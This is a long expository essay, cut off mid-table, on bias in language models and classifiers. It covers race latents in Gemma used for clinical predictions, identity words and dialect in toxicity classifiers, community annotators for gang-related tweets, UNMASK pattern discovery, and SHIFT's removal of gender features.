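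These examples do not show how strongly the word "cocaine" activates the latent by itself. A language model's activations at one word depend on the words before it, so the latent might respond to "cocaine" partly because the note has described the patient as Black. Changing only the stated race and measuring the activation at "cocaine" again would test this.

### Steering the prediction of belligerence

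Because the latent responded to violence, Ahsan and Wallace tested whether it affected predictions of which patients would become belligerent. Hospitals have practical reasons to predict aggression, but errors can affect some groups more than others. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* describes a model with an AUC of 0.81 that gave more false alarms for Black and Middle Eastern patients and for people the police had brought in.

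Ahsan and Wallace gave Gemma 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The answer had to begin with the patient's race, followed by "Yes" or "No" and then the reasoning. They steered the model by raising the latent's activation at each token:

new activation = old activation + α × highest activation of any latent

For example, if the highest activation is 50 and α is 0.03, the Black latent's activation rises by 1.5. The researchers also did this with latents for white people.

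| Model | Latent amplified | Answers that named the intended race | Change in "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | 100% | +51 percentage points |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | 80% | −1 point |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | 78% | +80 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | 100% | +9 points |

Across 500 accounts, a rise of 51 percentage points means the model judged about 255 more patients to be at risk. In one example, the model first said that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it described the patient as African American and answered "Yes", citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

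Ahsan and Wallace searched both models' reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. They conclude that the reasoning hides the real cause of the prediction. It is certainly a poor guide to what steering changed. But the models wrote it after answering "Yes" or "No", so it was a justification of the answer, not a record of the steps towards it. The missing terms also show that the reasoning left out the real cause only if race was that cause.

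### Race or violence?

Ahsan and Wallace describe this experiment as changing only the patient's race, but the latent's other associations make that doubtful. If one latent stands for Black identity, prison and gunshot wounds, amplifying it may strengthen all three. A stronger signal of violence could raise the predicted risk of belligerence for a patient of any race. In the larger model, "Yes" answers rose by 80 points, while 78% of answers described the patient as Black. So in at least a few cases, steering changed the predicted risk without making the model describe the patient as Black.

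The white latents are an imperfect comparison. In the middle layers, the latents that responded to "white" as a race also responded to phrases like "white blood cell", so Ahsan and Wallace took the white latents from much later layers. They therefore compared a latent that mixes race with violence with latents from a different depth that they had chosen for being specific to race. The comparison still shows that making the model name a race is not enough to produce "Yes" answers.

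The size of the effect also depends on how they chose α. Using a separate set of 100 accounts, they picked the value that gave the most "Yes" answers relative to how unnatural the text became. This is a sensible way to test whether steering can have an effect, but it favours large effects. To estimate the effect of an ordinary mention of race, they could have set the latent to the value it takes when a note contains "African-American".

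The mixture could itself be the bias. If the model uses the same internal direction for Black identity and violence, the words "African-American" in a note might also strengthen the association with violence. However, the autoencoder may have created some of the mixture. It is trained to use few latents, so it may combine things that often occur together even if the language model can distinguish them. A larger autoencoder might have separate latents for race and prison.

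A better test would vary the stated race and the latent independently. The same accounts could describe the patient as African American or white, with the latent either amplified or left alone. If changing the stated race from white to African American raised "Yes" answers by 5 points, but amplifying the latent raised them by 50 points even for patients described as white, most of the steering effect would come from something other than the patient's race. Ahsan and Wallace compared stated races for other medical questions, but not for belligerence.

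They could also amplify latents with narrower meanings. In the smaller model, they found another latent for the term "African-American" and one for "African" as a description of ethnicity. If these do not respond to prison or cocaine but still raise predicted belligerence, the case for an effect of race would be much stronger. Amplifying a prison latent that does not respond to race would show how much of the increase can come from violence alone.

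Studies that state the patient's race in the text have produced mixed results. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave a scientific language model a sentence about a patient who became "belligerent and violent" and was sent somewhere, with the destination left blank. The model filled in "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black one. This is an example of the association that Ahsan and Wallace suspected, though it comes from only one sentence.

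Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, put different races and genders into 98 sentence templates from real hospital notes. ClinicalBERT, a model trained on such notes, gave the word "agitated" a lower probability for Black men and women than for white men, and a higher one for Hispanic and Asian men. In the notes, the word was about equally common for Black and white patients, at 4.62 and 4.38 uses per 10,000 words. The study is small and ClinicalBERT is much older than Gemma, so this finding does not contradict the steering result. But it shows that one can't assume how mentioning a patient's race will affect the probability of a word related to aggression.

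### Removing the latent

If the Black latent causes biased output, setting it to zero should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace tried this first with invented patients. They asked Gemma to write 500 short stories about a patient with a particular condition and to include the patient's race, then counted how many patients were Black. They then either set the latent to zero or added an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

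| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction added | Latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting the latent to zero lowered the share of Black patients by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the instruction. The original shares were clearly exaggerated, but the right shares are less clear. Fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black patients, so the lowest share is not necessarily the most accurate.

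The more realistic tests used accounts of real hospital stays. Ahsan and Wallace inserted either "African-American" or "white" into each account and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a certain condition. They removed accounts that openly discussed the condition. In another test, Q-Pain, the model reads descriptions of patients who should all receive pain medication and is asked whether it would prescribe it. This time Ahsan and Wallace set seven latents to zero in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, all with clinical labels related to race or ethnicity.

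They measured the racial gap with logits, the scores that a language model turns into probabilities:

gap = [logit("Yes") − logit("No")] for Black patients − [logit("Yes") − logit("No")] for white patients

A positive gap means that the model's odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No" are higher when the patient is Black. A gap of 0.51 means they are about 1.7 times as high.

| Question | Model | Original gap | Effect of removing the race latents |
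|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | No clear change |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | +0.18 | 0.03 smaller |
| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | No clear change |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 0.05 smaller |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | No clear change |

The smaller model was more likely to prescribe pain medication to Black patients, and the larger one to white patients. Removing the race latents reduced neither bias, and removing them from five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

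Prompting therefore did worse than removing the latent in the invented stories but better in the realistic tasks. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, an article about the study, Ahsan points out that a prompted model may still give a biased answer, so users have to take its fairness partly on trust. Ahsan hopes that doctors could instead watch for a race latent that "lights up" when race is informing the output. But whether a latent is active does not establish whether race affected the answer. The estimated effect of any single race latent on these answers was at most about 0.07, while the gap for fibroids was 0.51, so a doctor who watched only those latents could miss most of the influence of race.

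Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out in realistic tasks and more mixed with medical concepts. If so, researchers would also have to remove some of the medical concepts, or check whether each one carried information about race. Checking each one would bring back the problem that the autoencoder was supposed to solve. Zhang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with an older method. They trained a model of hospital notes to make patients' social groups hard to recover from its activations, but this barely reduced the number of significant performance gaps between groups in 57 prediction tasks.

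In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found that race was spread over many neurons in three other language models. Some neurons they linked to Black identity promoted words such as "Harlem" and "segregation", while others promoted the names of African or Caribbean countries. They asked the models to guess patients' races from clues like language and country of origin. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the neurons associated with explicit terms for Asian people corrected about 80% of the errors in the test, but reversing those linked to languages and countries was less effective.

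This shows that a few neurons can strongly influence which race a model names. Hu and colleagues did not test diagnoses or treatments, so the result does not show whether changing those neurons would make medical decisions fairer. The model also had only three possible answers, so pushing it away from "Asian" would often produce "white" even if it had not interpreted the clues any better.

### When race is relevant

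Ahsan and Wallace do not want to erase race from the model completely. Deleting the word "Black" would leave many other clues to a patient's race in the notes, so complete removal would also require deleting medical information that correlates with race. If all information about race were removed, the model would have to give positive predictions equally often for each group, a standard called demographic parity.

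Suppose a condition affects 120 of 1,000 Black patients and 60 of 1,000 white patients. A test that had to flag 90 people in each group would miss at least 30 Black patients with the condition and wrongly flag at least 30 white patients without it. Hu and colleagues likewise argue that bias comes from how a model uses information about race, rather than from the model having that information.

Deciding when that use is appropriate takes medical judgement. In the pain test, race should make no difference, because every patient needs medication. Ahsan and Wallace apply the same standard to fibroids and gestational hypertension, because they want the model to base its answer on each patient's history rather than on how common the condition is in a group. But the question in the prompt is whether the patient is "at risk", and a doctor could reasonably consider a Black patient somewhat more likely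 to have fibroids than a white patient with an otherwise identical note. Some of the 0.51 gap might therefore be justified, and measuring the latent more precisely would not show how much.

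## Identity words and dialect in toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores text by how likely readers are to find it abusive. Websites use these scores to remove comments or to choose which ones a moderator checks first. Early classifiers treated the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, which seems harder to justify than a doctor considering a patient's race.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that gave sentences like "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. They trained it on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough that someone would probably leave the discussion.

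### A real correlation

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other words. The results are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

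| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The correlation between identity words and toxicity is real, and it could exist even if the raters judged every comment correctly. People often used "gay" in toxic comments, and harmless comments containing it were rare. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, so the problem differs between words and between websites. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists other possible causes, including the mix of people who use a site, prejudice among the raters, and how researchers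 choose which comments to label.

The harm depends on what the website does with the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

To weaken the classifier's association between identity words and toxicity, the researchers added to its training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used these words harmlessly. They tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial comments, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". The AUC on these comments rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. The AUC on ordinary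 comments hardly changed.

AUC is not very sensitive to this problem, so these small differences may understate it. As with the X-ray networks, AUC can be equally high within every group even when one group's scores are too high. In a simulation by the same team, AUC was 0.93 within each of three groups of comments but 0.79 on all the comments together.

A toxicity classifier should still see identity words, because they sometimes make a comment hateful. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, give the example of a comment that calls immigrants the opposite of hard work. Replacing "immigrants" with "my brother" turns it from hate speech into a family insult. Sen and colleagues trained classifiers partly on pairs like this, in which a small edit changes the correct label. For sexism, the F1 score fell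 from 0.84 to 0.81 on text from the same source but rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on text from a new source. The classifiers also relied less on words that just happened to accompany sexism in the training data.

### African American English

Labels can also be wrong because the people who assign them misunderstand the text. African American English is a dialect spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Its speakers understand both "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" as harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a public toxicity tool, gave the first sentence a score of 6% and the second a score of 95%.

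Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged tweets in the dialect much more often than other tweets.

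| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Inoffensive tweet classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection | Tweet without abuse classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reflect this. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly labelled 94.3% of tweets in African American English but only 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. Its accuracy and false positive rate on the dialect tweets can both be this high only if at least 87% of those tweets in the test data had the label "offensive". One reason may be that the researchers who built this collection started with 1,000 terms from a hate speech database.

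On a different set of tweets, the classifiers labelled more than twice as many in African American English as in white-aligned English "offensive" or "abusive". Sap and colleagues read this as bias because they assume, without testing it, that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Dias Oliva and colleagues later found that some drag queens' tweets scored as more toxic than those of white supremacists.

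Adding harmless examples can correct a lopsided sample, as it did for "gay". It would not help with dialect if the same annotators misread the new examples too. Sap and colleagues therefore told some annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. They asked five people per condition about each of 1,351 tweets. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

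| Information given | Could this offend anyone? | Does it offend you? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Reminding annotators that a tweet is in another dialect also doesn't teach them what it means.

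### Local readers in Chicago

Desmond Patton and colleagues at Columbia University wanted to detect aggression and grief in tweets by young Chicagoans with links to gangs, so that outreach workers could step in before an online argument led to a shooting. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project hired two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had recently left gangs. At first the men didn't see their knowledge as expertise, and they left out things they assumed everybody understood. They went on to interpret 185 tweets, and the project used their explanations to train social-work students.

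| In the tweet | What the local readers knew |
|---|---|
| A denial of having killed someone's friend | It is a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk |
| "Jay Smokin" | Jay is a dead rival, and naming marijuana after him is a boast about killing him |
| "Lacking" | Being caught off guard by rivals, often without a gun |
| Clapping hands | Shooting someone |
| A gang's hand sign pointing down | Disrespect for that gang; pointing up, it shows support |

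A stranger might take the song lyric for a reference to a real killing and see nothing aggressive in the remark about smoking. Local knowledge therefore corrects both false alarms and missed aggression.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) measured how far such readings differ. Another pair of local experts and two graduate students in social work labelled 1,851 tweets that contained pictures. The experts were a man in his early twenties from the community and a woman in her late twenties who worked in violence prevention. The students had first trained for weeks, including a week of observing the accounts of twenty users.

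| Label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The correlation between the students' and the experts' labels was 0.84 for loss and 0.78 for substance use, but only 0.38 for aggression. The two groups disagreed about aggression in 19% of tweets, and in about 95% of those cases the experts saw it and the students didn't. When the picture showed a hand gesture, they disagreed 42% of the time.

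The two students gave the same answer about aggression for 94% of tweets, and the two experts for 87%. The students agreed more often mainly because both rarely saw any aggression. The published percentages imply that both students marked the same tweet as aggressive only about 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for the experts. A project that took agreement as a sign of quality would still have preferred the students. Adding more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

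In interviews, the experts explained some of their labels. One recognised a handmade card as the type people send from prison, and therefore labelled the tweet as loss. Both recognised a drawing of several faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed.

But knowledge does not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have leaned towards "aggression" because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have wanted to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. The experts also admitted to ticking some wrong boxes. The study compares readers only with one another, not with what the writers meant or what happened afterwards, so it can't show how often the experts were right. The experts were also not stricter about everything. When a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed about substance use, the students were nearly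 always the ones who had ticked the box.

Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, used the same tweets to build a classifier. At least one annotator saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority did in only 185. For loss, the numbers were 397 and 308. A majority vote therefore discards far more of the aggression labels, where the experts had most to add. In a related project, *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), young people from the area helped settle disagreements between annotators.

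Patton and colleagues cite a New York case in which misinterpreted gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. The Chicago project decided to share its data and methods with violence-prevention groups but not with the police.

### Ten patterns found by UNMASK

Dixon and colleagues wrote their list of 51 identity words by hand, so they could measure bias only for words they had thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automate the search. They applied their method to CivilComments, a collection of online comments that comes with human labels for eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. The method works as follows:

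1. A language model reads small batches of comments without their toxicity labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment, such as a test for the word "idiot".
2. A second language model checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates. This reduced 1,695 proposals to 223.
3. The program runs each pattern on 5,000 comments and keeps those that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then selects the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
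4. It checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts "toxic" more often when the pattern is present.
5. A language model rewrites comments to remove the pattern without changing whether they are toxic. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and the second model checks the label.

The effect of a pattern is the average change in the classifier's prediction:

Δp = P(toxic | rewritten comment) − P(toxic | original comment)

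For example, if a rewrite lowers the predicted probability from 80% to 30%, Δp is −50 percentage points. Rewriting is necessary because, as with race in X-rays, a link in the data does not show that a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava found that two classifiers, built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, both depended on all ten patterns.

| Pattern | Δp, BERT | Δp, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
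| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
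| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Six of the patterns contain identity words, and together they cover six of the dataset's eight identities, all except male and female. Anyone who checked only the listed identities would have missed the insults, the interjections and the frequent use of "you". A simpler search for the single words most closely tied to toxicity missed the identity words, because its top ten were all insults.

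The effects are upper bounds because, when a comment contained several of the patterns, the language model removed them together and the program counted the whole change towards each. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a clear effect on BERT. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 rewritten comments still had the correct label, so faulty rewriting is unlikely to explain the results. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, so current language models may behave differently.

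The method counts insults as a shortcut, which is debatable. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested classifiers of film reviews, where removing words like "terrible" barely changed the predictions. They explain that such words are not a shortcut there, because they express the opinion that the classifier should detect. One could say the same of "idiot" in a toxic comment. The removal test shows that a classifier depends on a word, but a person still has to judge whether it should. A toxicity classifier may be right to depend on "idiot", but less than this one does. If a comment is still abusive without the word, a fall of 67 points means that the classifier could miss abuse in politer language.

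The patterns can also help repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to balance the training data and retrained BERT's final layer. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each identity. Accuracy in the worst of these sixteen groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as an earlier study had achieved with human identity labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

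Retraining with UNMASK's patterns instead of the list of insults made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones. It would wrongly flag fewer comments by Muslims who mention Islam, but it would also miss more abuse of Muslims.

### One agreed standard, or several

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a line of code. A test for the word "queer" returns true whether a stranger shouts it as an insult, a man uses it to describe himself, or he quotes the stranger in a complaint. A classifier that uses the whole sentence can often recognise the quotation. The reclaimed use is harder to recognise, because a word that members of a group use among themselves may still be offensive from an outsider, and the text may not show who is speaking. A website could ask its users about their race or sexuality, but many would object and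 some would lie.

Annotators face the same difficulty. Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues argue in *How we do things with words* (2019) that social concepts such as hate speech have no absolute ground truth, because several definitions can be valid and people contest them. Frey and colleagues found that their two experts sometimes disagreed with each other, and concluded that a tweet may have no single right reading.

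The case for a single standard is mostly practical. A website has to either publish a comment or remove it, and users can follow a rule or appeal against its misuse only if it is the same for everyone. People can choose a definition and state it openly even without a ground truth. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of Reddit that used a European human-rights court's statement on hate speech as its reference point. The danger is that nobody deliberately chooses a definition, and the standard becomes whatever most of the available annotators think.

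Suppose seven of ten annotators find a tweet offensive, and the three who don't are the only ones who speak its dialect. A majority vote labels the tweet offensive and leaves the split between the two groups out of the training data. Those who favour several standards would keep the groups' answers separate and train the classifier to predict both. This preserves what the dialect speakers know and represents the disagreement more accurately, but a website using the classifier still has to decide which group's answer to follow when they conflict.

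It is also unclear who speaks for a community. Two people cannot represent all of a neighbourhood's views, and relying on local readers does not always protect local writers from suspicion. Sap and colleagues' annotators found fewer tweets offensive once they thought about dialect, but the experts in Chicago saw several times as much aggression as the students did. Those extra warnings could save a life if an outreach worker used them to decide whom to visit, and a false alarm would only lead to an unneeded conversation. The same labels could lead to wrongful arrests if the police used them, so a single standard for "aggression" would suit one of these uses badly.

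If a person can review posts before anyone acts on them, it may be enough to know which posts are in dispute. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict where students and experts would disagree. Using only visible features of the pictures, such as guns and hand gestures, it reached an F1 score of about 0.55 after 50 tweets, compared with about 0.25 for a statistical baseline. Adding the tweets' text made the predictions worse, probably because there were too few examples. A project could use such a model to send posts that are likely to be disputed to local readers and leave the rest to the students.

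## Removing gender from a classifier of occupations

Dixon and colleagues made their toxicity classifier less likely to label text as toxic for containing the word "gay" by adding harmless passages with that word to its training data. This kind of repair needs examples in which the word and the label don't occur together, and sometimes nobody has any. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested a method for that situation, which they call SHIFT. A person looks through the latents that a classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to its task.

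Their data were short professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's occupation and gender. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that learned to recognise gender would fit the training labels perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

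### Sixty-seven latents

The classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's success on the training biographies.
2. Have a person inspect the latents that contribute most and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
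3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies, with those latents still switched off.

The contribution of a latent in the first step is

effect = −log P(correct label | latent set to zero) + log P(correct label)

For example, if the classifier gives the correct occupation a probability of 90% normally and 60% without the latent, the effect is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Calculating the effect of every latent this way would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects with gradients, much as DeGrave and colleagues did for the pixels of an X-ray.

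Sixty-seven latents had a large enough effect to inspect. For each one, the researchers looked at general texts that activated it and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. One latent responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They removed 55 of the 67.

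| Classifier | Correct occupation | Output matches gender | Correct occupation, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

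In the third column, 50% means that the output has no overall link with gender. The figures imply that the original classifier classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. After removal and retraining, it classified about 95% of the people who fitted the stereotype correctly, and about 91% of those who did not. The retrained classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no biographies of female professors or male nurses.

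Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of gender labels. The researchers couldn't tell what most neurons responded to, so they could not make similar judgements about them. One neuron was active on words that began with a capital letter, among other things. Raters gave the latents behind this classifier an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the neurons, but the raters were machine-learning researchers.

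A person can also specify what is relevant instead of what is irrelevant. Marks and colleagues chose twenty keywords, such as "hospital", "triage" and "tenure", and let a classifier use only a biography's similarity to each one. The classifier got 83.3% of occupations right.

The researchers had created the gender problem themselves, so they knew what to look for. Anyone would probably notice a latent that promotes "husband", because gender is a familiar category. The method would be harder to use on a shortcut that the inspector didn't recognise, such as a phrase that only one hospital's staff use.

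### Other autoencoders and automated judges

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that removal achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

In the original experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the procedure with newer types of autoencoder on Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma 2 2B. The newer types did better than the standard one, and a single autoencoder could be enough for good results.

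They also replaced the human inspector with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each latent related to gender and to profession. They compared its ratings with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Even after they adjusted the instructions, kappa was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and Claude often missed connections that people saw. But scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, so leaving it out made fairly little difference to which autoencoders did well.

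*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, therefore leaves out the judge and instead removes the latents that contribute most to a classifier trained to predict the unwanted attribute. This requires fewer resources and avoids the judge's biases, but it needs gender labels, and SHIFT's main advantage was that it didn't need them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the resulting score unreliable. When the test removed 500 latents, scores fell as the autoencoders received more training. When it removed ten, scores still fell for two of the four autoencoders. On artificial data, where the true features were known, better autoencoders tended to score lower when the test removed many latents.

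Chanin's results undermine the score as a way to rank autoencoders and suggest that removal can be much less complete than in the original experiment, but they do not test human judgement. For one standard autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.17 with ten latents removed and 0.35 with 500. The original experiment removed latents from many parts of a tiny model, whereas this test used one layer of a larger one.

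Better autoencoders may still help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. This raised accuracy in the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining, but the advantage almost disappeared after retraining (89.5% compared with 89.0%).

### What makes "she" irrelevant?

In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) test whether a word is irrelevant by imagining it replaced. In the sentence "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting", replacing "interesting" with "boring" would make the review negative, but replacing the director's name would not. They therefore call "interesting" causal and "Spielberg" spurious, and penalise large weights on spurious words during training. In their example, this lowered the weight of "Spielberg" from 0.874 to 0.290 and raised that of "interesting"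 from 0.576 to 0.712.

By this test, "she" is spurious in a biography, since changing it to "he" would not turn a nurse into a professor. But the test is less clear when the labels record people's decisions. Wang, Shu and Culotta also call gender and race spurious for predicting law school admission. If an admissions committee had discriminated against women, changing an applicant's gender could have changed the recorded decision, and gender would count as causal under their test. So they must be rejecting it because admissions should not depend on gender.

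Samuel Bell and Skyler Wang separate these reasons in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that comes from chance or a third factor rather than a causal link. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined, only 12 used a causal definition. The others mostly objected to a correlation because it did not generalise to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was not something a human would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons. The table applies each meaning to the biographies.

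| Reason for calling a feature spurious | "Nurse" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| It is not causally connected to the label | Usually not spurious: people write "nurse" because of the person's job | Spurious in the training set, where the researchers' selection created the perfect link, though gender can influence which job people enter |
| It is irrelevant to the task | Relevant, because it names the occupation | Irrelevant, because it says nothing about the person's work |
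| It fails on new data | Usually works, but could fail for a professor of nursing | Fails on the balanced test set, but a weaker link holds wherever most nurses are women |
| A human would not use it | Anyone would use it | A careful reader would ignore it, but people do guess from gender |
| It is harmful | Rarely | Yes, if a search for professors leaves out women |

The answers for "she" conflict. Suppose a population has equal numbers of nurses and professors, and women make up 90% of the nurses and 45% of the professors. If a biography contains no useful information except "she", the probability that its subject is a nurse is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45), or 67%. A classifier that ignored the pronoun would make more errors in this population, so someone who wanted only the most accurate guesses would have a reason to keep it.

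Marks and colleagues were entitled to remove gender because they had defined the task as recognising a person's occupation whatever their gender. Results on the balanced test set show that they succeeded, but can't independently establish that gender was irrelevant, because the test set reflects the same decision.

Bell and Wang similarly argue that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so researchers who want a model to generalise have to choose which future data matter, and they rarely say which. Calling a correlation harmful also requires a choice. Most nurses in the world are women, so an image generator that draws nurses as women reproduces a real pattern, but its users may not want it to.

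### How deleting a feature can reduce accuracy

Removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate even if the feature adds no information. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) explain this using models that have more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to produce the set with the smallest weights.

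In one of their examples, three relevant features a, b and c determine the outcome y and a spurious feature s:

y = 2a + 2b + 2c

s = a + 2b − 2c

The only training example has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Without s, the smallest weights that fit give the prediction 2a. With s, the model can fit the example with smaller weights by predicting a + s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Substituting the formula for s turns this prediction into 2a + 2b − 2c. Although b and c do not vary in training, using s gives the model the right weight for b and the wrong one for c.

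| New example | True outcome | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
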